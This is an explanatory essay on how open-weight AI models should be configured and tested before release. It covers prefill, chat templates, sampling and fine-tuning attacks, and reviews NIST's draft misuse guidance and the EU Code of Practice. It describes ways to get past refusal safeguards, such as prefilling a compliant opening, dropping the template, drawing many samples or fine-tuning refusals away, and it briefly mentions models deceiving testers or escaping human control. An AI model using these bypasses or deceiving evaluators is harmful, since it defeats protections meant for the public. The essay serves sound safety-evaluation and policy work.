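# Test Conditions for Open-Weight AI Models Before Release: What Standards and Regulatory Guidance Require

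## What a released model's configuration is and what testing it can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In a language model, they determine which piece of text is likely to follow any given text. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then run the model on machines that the developer doesn't control.

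Before release, developers commonly test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Governments and standards bodies have begun to describe how to do this testing. With open weights, testers must first decide exactly what to test, because the weights run only inside a configuration, meaning everything around the weights that a user can set. The configuration that the developer ships or recommends (the developer defaults) is only one of many. A test condition is one fully specified configuration, together with the number of attempts the tester gets and the tester's level of access to the model.

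### One request, followed through the layers

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them. Besides the weights, such a release usually includes documentation, suggested settings, a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, the numbered pieces the model computes with. The chat template is the fixed markup that turns a conversation into the single text string given to the model.

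OpenAI's documentation of harmony, the format on which it trained the gpt-oss models, uses the example question "What is 2 + 2?" The template puts a marker in front of the question to open a message, adds the word "user", and closes the message with another marker. It then opens a second message, labels it "assistant", and leaves it unfinished. The model takes this string as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The output uses the same markup. It starts with a note in a channel called "analysis" that this is simple arithmetic, followed by a message with the answer in a channel called "final" and a marker telling the software to stop. A chat window would show only "2 + 2 = 4."

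A conversation therefore reaches the model only as marked-up text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the public open-weight models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Its example is Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a parent model but mark the user's turn with different symbols because their makers trained them on different symbols. Hugging Face's software stores the template as an attribute of the tokenizer, and *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains how users can write their own. The shipped template can also be wrong. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a post on the gpt-oss-120b download page, a user listed places where the template departed from OpenAI's published format, mostly in the handling of tools. A tester who reports results "under the defaults" would have to say whether that means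 the shipped template or the published format.

Nothing in the weights enforces the template. The model can run on any sequence of tokens, but it is trained to work well on strings of the expected shape, and quality may drop when a user departs from that shape. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers can make performance drastically worse, and that a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it if the string lacks the marker that opens the reply. Such malfunctions also matter for safety, because a model that produces garbage outside its template is not much use to an attacker. Testers have to measure how much quality remains outside the template for each model.

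Besides the markup, the user controls the system prompt and which tools are connected. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In OpenAI's example, the system prompt tells the model to respond in riddles, and the model answers the sum with a riddle. (In harmony, the system prompt goes in what OpenAI calls the developer message. A separate system message contains the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort level, and someone running the weights can edit both messages.) Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a web browser or a Python interpreter.

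Prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Someone who prefills "In Roman numerals, the answer is" will probably get a numeral such as "IV". Hugging Face documents prefill as an ordinary convenience, for example when a program needs the reply to begin as a valid data record, and its library has a setting for it. Models that write out reasoning before they answer can be prefilled in either the reasoning or the visible answer. Prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything in it, while prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open.

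Raw completion omits the template entirely. The user enters plain text, such as the first lines of an arithmetic worksheet ending in "2 + 2 =", and the model continues it. Nothing in that text indicates a conversation with an assistant.

Sampling settings govern how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The best known setting is temperature. Near zero, the software nearly always takes the likeliest token, while higher values let unlikely ones through. This hardly matters for simple arithmetic, but it matters a good deal for rare behaviour, because the user can also draw as many replies as the hardware allows. If a model gives a harmful answer on one try in a hundred, a tester who draws one reply per question will most likely see a refusal. But if the tries are independent, a user who draws 100 replies has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, chance of getting at least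 one harmful answer. With 500 replies, the chance is above 99 percent.

Developers can add filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI has released filter models with open weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, these models are meant to classify content against a policy that the user supplies. A filter protects only if someone runs it, and on a private machine the owner decides whether to do so.

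Last come the weights themselves. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it changes the numbers. A fine-tuning attack uses it to remove the model's safeguards or to add harmful skill. (A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, including the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, as well as filters.)

Even in its default configuration, gpt-oss writes text in an analysis channel that OpenAI says it did not train to the same safety standards as the final answer. OpenAI advises developers not to show this text to their users, but anyone who downloads and runs the model can read it. A test that scores only the final answer therefore leaves out part of the output they can see.

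### How an API differs

With an API, the provider makes most of these choices. It applies the template, so people who use gpt-oss through an API or a ready-made host need not think about the format, as OpenAI notes. It also runs the filters. It may let customers write a system prompt or adjust the temperature, and some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the provider decides whether to offer these options and can withdraw them. It can also watch for misuse, suspend an account, patch a weakness soon after someone finds it, or take the model offline.

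A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. It adds that businesses building on the models will in some contexts have to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own services. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns developers that options for rolling back a model are severely limited once its weights are widely available.

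The line between open-weight and closed models is not perfectly sharp, because many companies host open-weight models behind their own APIs, and their customers use them much as they would a closed model. But each host has to implement the template itself. OpenAI published *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* because hosts have to get this right, and it also gives outsiders a way to check a host's work. The same weights can therefore be in use under several slightly different configurations at once, even before anyone has tried to attack the model.

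A provider that tests its own API has tested something close to what customers will get, and if the test missed a problem, the provider can change the service and test again. A pre-release test of an open-weight model informs a single decision, whether to publish, and any problem it misses remains in the copies people have downloaded.

### Two questions a test can ask

A pre-release test can measure the most a model is able to do. Bringing out that performance is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates advanced models, describes it as evaluation at the upper limit of a model's abilities, with methods that range from carefully crafted prompts to external tools. The danger is that testers underestimate the model. If they stop after one clumsy prompt, their result will be lower than what a more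 persistent criminal could achieve.

A test can also check whether the model's safeguards hold against an adversary, which is called safeguard testing. The testers start with something they don't want the model to do and try to get the model to do it anyway. A useful result includes which methods worked, after how many attempts and with what access. Both NIST's draft and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treat the two kinds of test under separate headings.

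A refusal under the developer defaults answers neither question, as three hypothetical models illustrate. Model A learned dangerous chemistry in training and was later trained to refuse questions about it, but it stops refusing when someone prefills its reply with "Sure, the first step is". Model B learned the same chemistry and keeps refusing through prefills, rewordings and hundreds of repeated tries. Model C never learned the chemistry, and refuses because it received the same refusal training as the others. If a tester asks each model 100 dangerous questions under the defaults, with one reply per question, all three refuse every time.

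The three models have the same score but pose different risks. Elicitation would separate C, which lacks the capability, from A and B. Safeguard testing would separate A from B, but B's result depends on the level of access. If the developer publishes B's weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model, and this may overcome refusals that withstood every prompt. According to NIST's draft, real refusals are more like A's than B's. The draft calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and gives the example of models that comply once an adversary reframes the request or adds text to it.

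The default test is still useful. It shows what an ordinary person will encounter when they download the model and run it as shipped, which is probably the most common case by far. It will also catch a model that gives dangerous material to anyone who asks. But it can't support a claim about what a motivated person could get from the model.

For open weights the two questions overlap, because an attacker can alter the weights, and good elicitation then removes refusal training along with other obstacles. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b shows this. The company first tested the default model's capabilities and found it below its "High" threshold in each of the three risk areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It then acted as the attacker and fine-tuned the model for harm in the first two areas. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded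 that the altered model still fell short of High. This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate because it concerns the model at something like its worst, although OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. A prefill takes seconds and no skill, while OpenAI's fine-tuning used its own training software, which it calls field-leading, so a worst-case test alone doesn't show how many people could get part of the way there with little effort.

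### What kinds of official text there are

Official texts on testing differ in force at least as much as in content. The weakest are voluntary guidelines, which a developer can ignore without breaking any rule. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that opened the second version of NIST's draft guidelines to public comment until 15 March 2025, presents the draft as voluntary best practice.

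The EU's AI Act legally binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its Article 55 puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, followed on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

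Statutes tend to state duties in general terms, and a code of practice can fill in the detail. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the EU's code as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission, providers that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. However, the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission also promised that during the first year, which is now over, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

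A technical standard is a document from a standards body, such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, that sets out requirements or test methods in enough detail for someone to check a product against them. Standards are normally voluntary too, but contracts and laws can make them binding by referring to them. A voluntary code can also become a standard. The UK government plans to turn its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) into a global standard through ETSI, a European standards institute.

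The force of a provision in any of these texts can depend on a single word. The ISO/IEC (2021) directives for drafting international standards reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions, and keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law. These distinctions let readers tell exactly what they have to do to claim conformity. The directives do not permit "will" for requirements. The EU code uses it throughout, as in "Signatories will", to express a commitment by those who signed. NIST's draft is full of plain imperatives, which would be requirements in an ISO test method, but NIST labels them recommendations, and many begin with "consider".

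Whether a developer must run a particular test depends on how the provision is worded. Under "The tester shall run the test with a prefilled reply", a tester who skips the prefill cannot claim to have followed the standard. Under "Signatories will run the test with a prefilled reply", a signatory who skips it has broken a commitment, but a non-signatory has not. "Consider running the test with a prefilled reply" requires a developer only to think about it, so one who decides against it has still followed the text. "Signatories will test under adversarial conditions, e.g. with a prefilled reply" requires adversarial conditions of some sort, so a signatory who uses reworded prompts and never tries a prefill has arguably complied.

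## What NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk says about test conditions

The US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, has written two published drafts of NIST's misuse guideline, NIST AI 800-1. The first came out on 26 July 2024, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments, and the second draft, about three times as long, followed on 15 January 2025. NIST said it had expanded the advice on evaluation methods, added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and put more weight on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. NIST said it had also revised the text so that developers of open models could apply it proportionately.

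### A draft that outlived its executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines to help developers test their models adversarially. The draft cites that order as one of its foundations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since tested open models.

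Neither event cancelled the draft. It was voluntary, so the revocation removed no developer's obligations. NIST also bases the draft on the National AI Initiative Act, a statute, which a president can't repeal by order. NIST kept collecting comments after the revocation, and its announcement, last edited on 4 February 2025, still invited them until 15 March. The revocation did end the presidential instruction to produce such guidelines, which may be why no final version followed, though NIST has given no reason.

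There is little evidence of the draft's status after March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a timeline of the two consultations, ends with the close of comments that month. A March 2026 note at the top of Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), a news story, describes the guide as "still an active and current initiative" as of August 2025. The note is weak evidence because it also treats a comment period that had closed a year earlier as still open. NIST's own page still presented the text as a second draft in March 2026. None of these sources records a final version or a withdrawal. A developer reading NIST AI 800-1 in October 2026 should treat it as an unfinished draft and check whether NIST has acted since March.

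### Which models count as dual-use

NIST took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from the executive order and printed it in a glossary, so the definition doesn't depend on the order remaining in force. The model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to do so. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and escaping human control by deception.

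Because of the phrase "could be easily modified," the definition depends partly on what a model could do after an outsider modifies it. A developer therefore can't decide whether the guidance applies by observing the model under its default settings. The glossary also counts models that reach users with technical safeguards, so neither refusal training nor a filter takes a model out of scope. Of the three hypothetical models that refused every dangerous chemistry question, A and B would qualify if they were large enough, since both had learned the chemistry. C, which had not, would qualify only if someone could easily teach it the chemistry.

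The definition contains no measure of cost, time or skill for what counts as "easily" modifying a model. Someone who strips out a model's refusals with a small dataset and a rented machine has presumably modified it easily. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as harmful as possible, using its own training software, is a less clear case. The minimum size is also awkward for open-weight models, because a model with 8 billion parameters falls outside the definition however dangerous its fine-tuned versions turn out to be. NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models, but leaves those to other guidance.

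### Practice 4.1: getting the most out of the model

NIST's draft guidance sets out seven objectives. For each, it suggests practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and records that would document the work. Developers may use other practices, but NIST suggests that they keep comparable records and explain why those practices work at least as well. Objective 4 covers measurement, with Practice 4.1 on capabilities and Practice 4.2 on safeguards.

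The fourth recommendation under Practice 4.1 bears most directly on configurations. Testers should "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" by adjusting prompts or software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or using "other means". (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and retry.) The recommendation is not softened with "consider". A capability test that only asks questions under the default settings and counts refusals would not meet it, because such a test does not try to maximize performance.

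How much more the recommendation rules out depends on how it is read. The list ends in "or", so a developer could argue that better prompts alone were enough. But if fine-tuning would have raised the score, a tester who stopped at prompts hasn't maximised it. The stricter reading seems to me closer to the plain English, but nobody can fully meet it, since a tester can always try one more thing. NIST addresses this in its next recommendation, which says that if a threat actor could put in more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the developer should account for the gap when interpreting the results.

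NIST gives no method for estimating how much further elicitation could raise a model's performance after release. Appendix E, on cyberattacks, suggests forming "evidence-based hypotheses" about the increase, with a larger allowance for a model unlike its predecessors. It also acknowledges that a time-limited test can't reproduce the experimentation that attackers and the wider security community do after release, and that better ways of estimating its effect are still needed. The increase is probably largest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it and share improvements with others.

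Another recommendation under Practice 4.1 could undercut the instruction to maximise performance. Developers may begin with automated or otherwise cheap tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and move to costlier ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. This saves money when the cheap test is easier than the real task, because a model that fails an easy test will fail a hard one. But a model can also fail by refusing. If the cheap test runs under default settings, the developer may mistake a trained refusal for a lack of capability and stop testing. The instruction to maximise performance applies to evaluation tasks in general, so it should cover the cheap tests too, but NIST doesn't say this explicitly.

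The same problem arises when a developer compares models. Because the guidance covers only marginal risk, NIST encourages comparison with "proxy models", deployed models of similar capability. In an example in Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, laboratory studies have found that an older model gives real help with making viruses. A new model scores far lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and its developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. That conclusion doesn't follow if the older model was tested with thorough elicitation and the new one with default settings. Appendix E suggests equalising the computing cost spent on each model, but no part of the guidance recommends running both under the same configuration.

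NIST suggests describing each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts and inference parameters (settings such as temperature). The list doesn't mention the chat template, but a careful developer would include it, because nobody could reliably reproduce the test without knowing it.

### Practice 4.2: what the red team gets

In Practice 4.2, NIST recommends finding out whether an adequately resourced red team (a group that plays the attacker) can misuse the model to reach a set goal "in a realistic deployment context". For a model behind an API, that context is the developer's own service. NIST doesn't spell out the context for downloadable weights, but since anyone can download the file, it almost certainly has to include a private machine with no filters, no account to suspend and no limit on attempts.

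NIST also recommends giving the red team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. When a developer publishes the weights, an attacker has the weights, the template, the documentation and whatever the developer disclosed about its safety training. A red team that works only through a chat window therefore has less information than the attackers it imitates. The case for testing an open-weight model beyond its defaults follows almost directly from this recommendation, which is the firmest support for such testing in Practice 4.2.

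The recommendation on access is more explicit but weaker. Developers should "consider each level of access to a model that a threat actor might have", from a limited API up to the code and parameters, and determine the minimum level (if any) at which the red team succeeds. If a red team fails through the API but succeeds within a day of getting the weights, the developer knows that its safeguards depend on keeping the weights private. If the weights are going to be public, tests with less access still show how much skill an attacker needs, but only tests with the weights can show whether the safeguards hold.

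NIST's highest level of access covers everything a red team can do with direct access to a model's parameters. The team can prefill a reply, drop the chat template, draw a thousand answers or fine-tune the model, and these require very different amounts of resources. A red team that had the weights but ran only the shipped configuration would still count as having tested at the highest level. The level of access shows what the team could have done, but the documentation NIST suggests (the team's goal, expertise, resources, time and level of access, with a high-level summary of results) wouldn't necessarily show what it tried.

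NIST also suggests considering tests of the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a downstream system. For open weights, "without safeguards" could mean the model with its filters switched off, an earlier version from before refusal training, or the finished model after a fine-tuning attack has removed its refusals. Testing with the filters off shows what any downloader could get in a minute. The version from before refusal training may be the most informative about capability, but no downloader has it. Only the fine-tuned version represents what a determined attacker would build from the published file.

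### Safeguards that have to survive publication

In Section 4, on the challenges of managing misuse risk, NIST warns that testing may not give much assurance because few techniques exist to judge whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. Its two examples of brittleness, rewording a request and adding text to it, require only a chat window. Under Practice 5.1, developers should still have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it.

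Read with Appendix B, a table of possible mitigations, this implies that developers need to fine-tune open-weight models to test some safeguards, though NIST does not say so. Most of the table covers services, with measures such as blocking queries, limiting access, and rolling a model back. The measures that remain in a downloaded model are those applied in training, such as filtering dangerous material out of the data, refusal training, unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge), and methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards. A developer that relies on resistance to fine-tuning can get evidence for it only by fine-tuning. Relying on filtered data raises a similar problem, because Appendix D notes that an attacker who gets the weights can fine-tune on the excluded material. Appendix D discusses this as a danger of theft, but an attacker can get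 open weights without stealing them.

Under Practice 5.3, a developer that can't adequately manage the risk should determine whether to modify or delay the deployment. NIST suggests considering a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk the developer estimated and the risk it anticipates in the real world. It allows for attackers learning new ways to misuse or augment the model and bypass its safeguards. The margin should be larger where the risk is more severe or less certain. Both conditions call for a larger margin for open-weight models, since a technique discovered two years after release works on every copy already downloaded. NIST doesn't say how large the margin should be, so a developer can choose a small one and still follow the suggestion.

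Because rollback is limited once the weights are out, Appendix B also suggests releasing a model in stages, for instance through an API first. Staged release gives the developer evidence about what people try to do with the model. But during the API stage the developer still controls the template and the filters, and may not allow prefills or fine-tuning, so an API stage without incidents would provide little evidence about what happens when users control those things.

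### Where the appendices mention configurations

The draft comes closest to calling for several test configurations in Appendix D.2.2, which covers methods for chemical and biological evaluations. There, NIST notes that even "different configurations of the same evaluation" can give different results because of tool configurations, grading methods and other test conditions. For example, joint pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python and use bioinformatics software.

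NIST suggests that organisations measure tasks with diverse approaches, grading methods and model configurations before deployment, document the differences, and err on the side of caution when results conflict. It also suggests that they take steps to minimise false negatives, meaning wrong conclusions that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Under this advice, the developer of Model A, which refuses under the default settings but answers after a prefill, would count the answer. This rule is sensible, and it is the closest the draft comes to a principle for interpreting results across configurations.

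The passage describes only what developers "can" do. NIST describes the appendix as initial considerations, and it covers only chemical and biological risk. The appendix doesn't specify which configurations developers should vary, so a developer could follow the passage by changing the tools and the grading method while always using its own template.

Appendix D also suggests sharing the number of runs and the sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p. (Top-p limits the choice of the next token to the most likely candidates, up to a chosen total probability.) Appendix E covers repeated attempts in a little more detail, noting that in some cyberattacks a model can try many times, such as by sending one input after another to a vulnerable web application, while in others it must succeed on the first try. Testers can run more trials and take a majority vote, or take the best outcome where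 they can verify success. The best of many attempts is the right measure for someone who owns the hardware and needs one good answer.

Appendix E also explains how to avoid misleading results during elicitation. Testers tune their prompts and scaffolding on a "development set" of similar tasks, read the transcripts to see why the model failed, and only then run the best version on the separate "test set". They can report ablation experiments, which remove one technique at a time to show how much each contributed. NIST's examples of techniques are prompts, agent scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, but a tester could use the same method to measure how much a prefill or a changed template adds.

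### What is named, what is implied and what is missing

The January 2025 draft doesn't mention prefills, chat templates, raw completion or system prompts, including in Appendix E and the 111 endnotes. The table lists the parts of a configuration that a downloader controls, with the draft's closest wording for each.

| What the downloader controls | Nearest wording in NIST's draft | Standing |
|---|---|---|
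| System prompt | "Adjusting prompts" (Practice 4.1) | By inference |
| Chat template, raw completion | Enough detail to reproduce an evaluation (4.1); "other means" | By inference |
| Prefill | "Other means" (4.1) | By inference |
| Sampling settings | Inference parameters (4.1); temperature and top-p (Appendix D) | Explicit for reporting, not for varying |
| Number of attempts | Number of runs (Appendix D); extra trials (Appendix E) | Explicit, as an option |
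| Tools and scaffolding | Practice 4.1; Appendices C, D and E | Explicit |
| Filters | Consider testing without safeguards (4.2) | Explicit, as something to consider |
| Weights | Fine-tuning to maximise performance (4.1); access to parameters (4.2) | Explicit for capability; by inference for removing safeguards |

The missing items matter less for capability than for safeguards. A developer that has fine-tuned away a model's refusals and measured the resulting model's capability learns little more about capability from a prefill. But, as with OpenAI's worst-case test, it hasn't learned how many people could do harm with little effort. Under Practice 1.3, developers should consider the number of malicious actors and their capacity to do harm, but NIST doesn't connect that number to the low-effort attacks that open weights make possible.

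The phrase "other means" is a reasonable drafting choice, because a list of techniques would date quickly and the phrase can cover new ones. But it makes compliance hard to check. A developer that only tried dozens of reworded prompts through its own template could say in good faith that it had followed both practices, and an outsider could not cite a sentence in the draft that contradicts that claim.

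### What changed for open models between the drafts

The July 2024 draft was more explicit about weights. Its Practice 4.1 recommended estimating how much harm an attacker could do if "given access to the weights" and free to combine the model with other tools. The January 2025 draft drops that phrase and instead names methods, including fine-tuning. The two drafts are about equally demanding on capability tests. The July draft specified the attacker's access but asked only for systems "reasonably optimized" for the task, while the January draft asks for the maximum and leaves the attacker's access to Practice 4.2.

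The January draft cut more from Practice 4.2. Under the July draft, a developer had to verify that a capable red team had failed in order to claim that a threat actor was unlikely to succeed. Under the January draft, the developer evaluates whether the red team can succeed, but the draft no longer ties this to the claim. The July documentation included red-team results at varying levels of access, which for an open-weight model would have shown what publishing the weights changes. The January documentation includes only the level of access that the team received. The July draft also recommended stating the period over which red-team results were meant to hold, and assuming that attackers would know everything that became public in that time. For published weights, that period has no natural end. The January draft replaces this recommendation with a reference to the feasibility of rapidly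 fixing disclosed flaws, which a developer can't do in copies it doesn't control.

The January draft added a suggestion to test with and without safeguards, a mention of prompts and inference parameters as things to record, and material on configurations in the appendices. It moved the discussion of weights in Appendix B from a row about whether access is appropriate to one about releasing in stages. It also added that developers who make weights available should keep a channel for learning about misuse and work with the platforms that host the model.

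The wording on deployment also softened. Objective 5 of the July draft said developers should increase access, including by releasing weights, only when they were managing misuse risk adequately and within their own risk tolerance. The January version has developers base deployment decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work. The July draft also listed modifying, delaying or cancelling a risky deployment as options, and the January version omits cancelling. NIST described the revisions as support for both open and closed models, and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Neither has said which comments led to which change.

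## What the EU Code of Practice says about test conditions

NIST's draft is not binding, but in the European Union a developer that markets one of the most capable models has a legal duty to test it. The Code of Practice is the European Commission's preferred way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter is stricter than NIST's draft on several points that matter for open weights, but it doesn't mention prefills, chat templates, raw completion or sampling temperature. Whether a signatory has to test them depends on general clauses and on a glossary that defines ordinary words such as "including".

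### The duty in the AI Act

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also assess and mitigate risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. For an open-weight model, much of that use happens on machines the provider can't monitor. The Act doesn't define adversarial testing, or specify the configuration to test, the number of attempts or the access testers should have.

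Annex XI requires providers of models with systemic risk to document how they evaluated the model, including their criteria, metrics, results and method for identifying its limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe in detail their adversarial testing and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. A provider that tested only the developer's default settings could truthfully provide all of this. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, would have to notice that other settings had not been tested.

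Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation if the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. The exemption doesn't cover the evaluation duty in Article 55. It also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so their providers must produce the Article 53 documentation too. Recital 104 explains that transparency and an open licence aren't sufficient grounds for exempting a model that presents systemic risk. The code's transparency chapter has the same limit, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

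Many open-weight models also fall outside Article 55 because they aren't advanced enough. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the text, includes a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. They wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be in scope. They warned that the threshold might soon catch hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission does so, an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones could fall out of scope even if its training compute exceeded the threshold.

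People who download a model and fine-tune it may become providers too. But the chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) that duties should apply to modifiers only in clearly specified cases, and only to the extent of the modification. Most altered copies of a model will therefore reach users without further testing. The original developer's evaluation before release is probably the only one legally required.

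### From sources of risk to the attacker

Signatories start by identifying the systemic risks that their model poses. Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of risk under a heading that covers "model configurations", the model's properties and the context of its release. The 13 items include access to tools and computing power, release and distribution strategies, and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". The appendix does not explain what a configuration is, and none of the items is a template or a prompt. However, the item on guardrails covers the result of dropping the chat template to get past refusals, because doing so removes a guardrail by adversarial means.

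Signatories always have to treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They therefore don't need the list of sources to decide that these risks exist. The sources matter when signatories decide on release, because they add a safety margin at that stage. Under Measure 4.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, the margin has to take into account changes in the sources of risk and the possibility that testers under-elicited the model or that someone will circumvent or deactivate its safeguards.

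After identifying a risk, signatories write scenarios for how it could come about (Measure 2.2), and these scenarios determine how hard they have to test. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. Signatories "will at least" match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their scenarios and the context in which they expect people to use the model.

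A developer writes its own scenarios, so it could include only amateurs who can't fine-tune a model. The glossary partly limits this. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work to enhance a model so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", and they call for "appropriate" scenarios, meaning ones suitable and necessary for assessing the risk. The choice of attacker matters far more for techniques that take substantial skill or resources than for simple ones. A scenario with a well-funded group calls for fine-tuning, while one with a lone amateur may not, but either attacker can type the first words of the model's reply. Any scenario that begins with someone downloading the weights therefore includes prefills, altered templates and repeated attempts, however unskilled the attacker.

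The clause on expected use also covers more for open weights than for an API. It includes integrations into AI systems that the developer plans or considers, and those that people currently use for similar models, if the developer knows of them and "cannot exclude" a similar use of its own model. An API provider can exclude many uses by contract and by software, but a developer that publishes weights can exclude hardly any. If the developer knows that people run comparable models in desktop programs that let them edit the model's reply before it continues, the expected use context includes such editing on a fair reading. The appendix mentions scaffolding and tool access rather than editing replies, but it gives those two as examples.

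*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reads the clause in the same way, treating the matching of misuse actors and expected use as the requirement and the techniques as examples. It then compares the clause with the practices of eight developers. One of these practices is reporting pass@5 results, where a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Someone running a model on a private machine can make many more attempts, and five will reveal a one-in-a-hundred success only about 5 percent of the time. Rate limits are on the list of things to adapt, and a downloaded model has none, so a signatory would have to explain why it stopped at five.

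### What "including" and "e.g." commit a signatory to

Appendix 3.3 covers safeguards, which the code calls safety mitigations. Signatories will ensure that their evaluations assess how well these work, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using crafted inputs to get past a model's refusals. The breadth and depth of the evaluations should match how much the decision to accept the risk depends on the mitigations.

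The Code of Practice's glossary defines "including" as introducing a "non-exhaustive set that is to be understood as the minimum required", so the items that follow the word are mandatory. A signatory that assesses its safeguards only with non-adversarial requests has therefore not met its commitment. The glossary does not define "e.g.", so fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking are only examples of the required adversarial testing.

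On its own, this would leave a large gap, since rewording a request counts as jailbreaking. The next sentence of the appendix narrows the gap by committing signatories to at least state-of-the-art techniques. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, which is what providers themselves accept as best, so a developer can't defend a narrow test by pointing out that its competitors run the same one. If researchers have published a prefill attack that works on similar models, a test that omits it is hard to call state of the art. The AI Office would still have to establish this, because the text doesn't settle it.

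Signatories must also consider how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted the safeguards, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Even before testing, an output filter shipped with open weights is weak on both criteria, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter.

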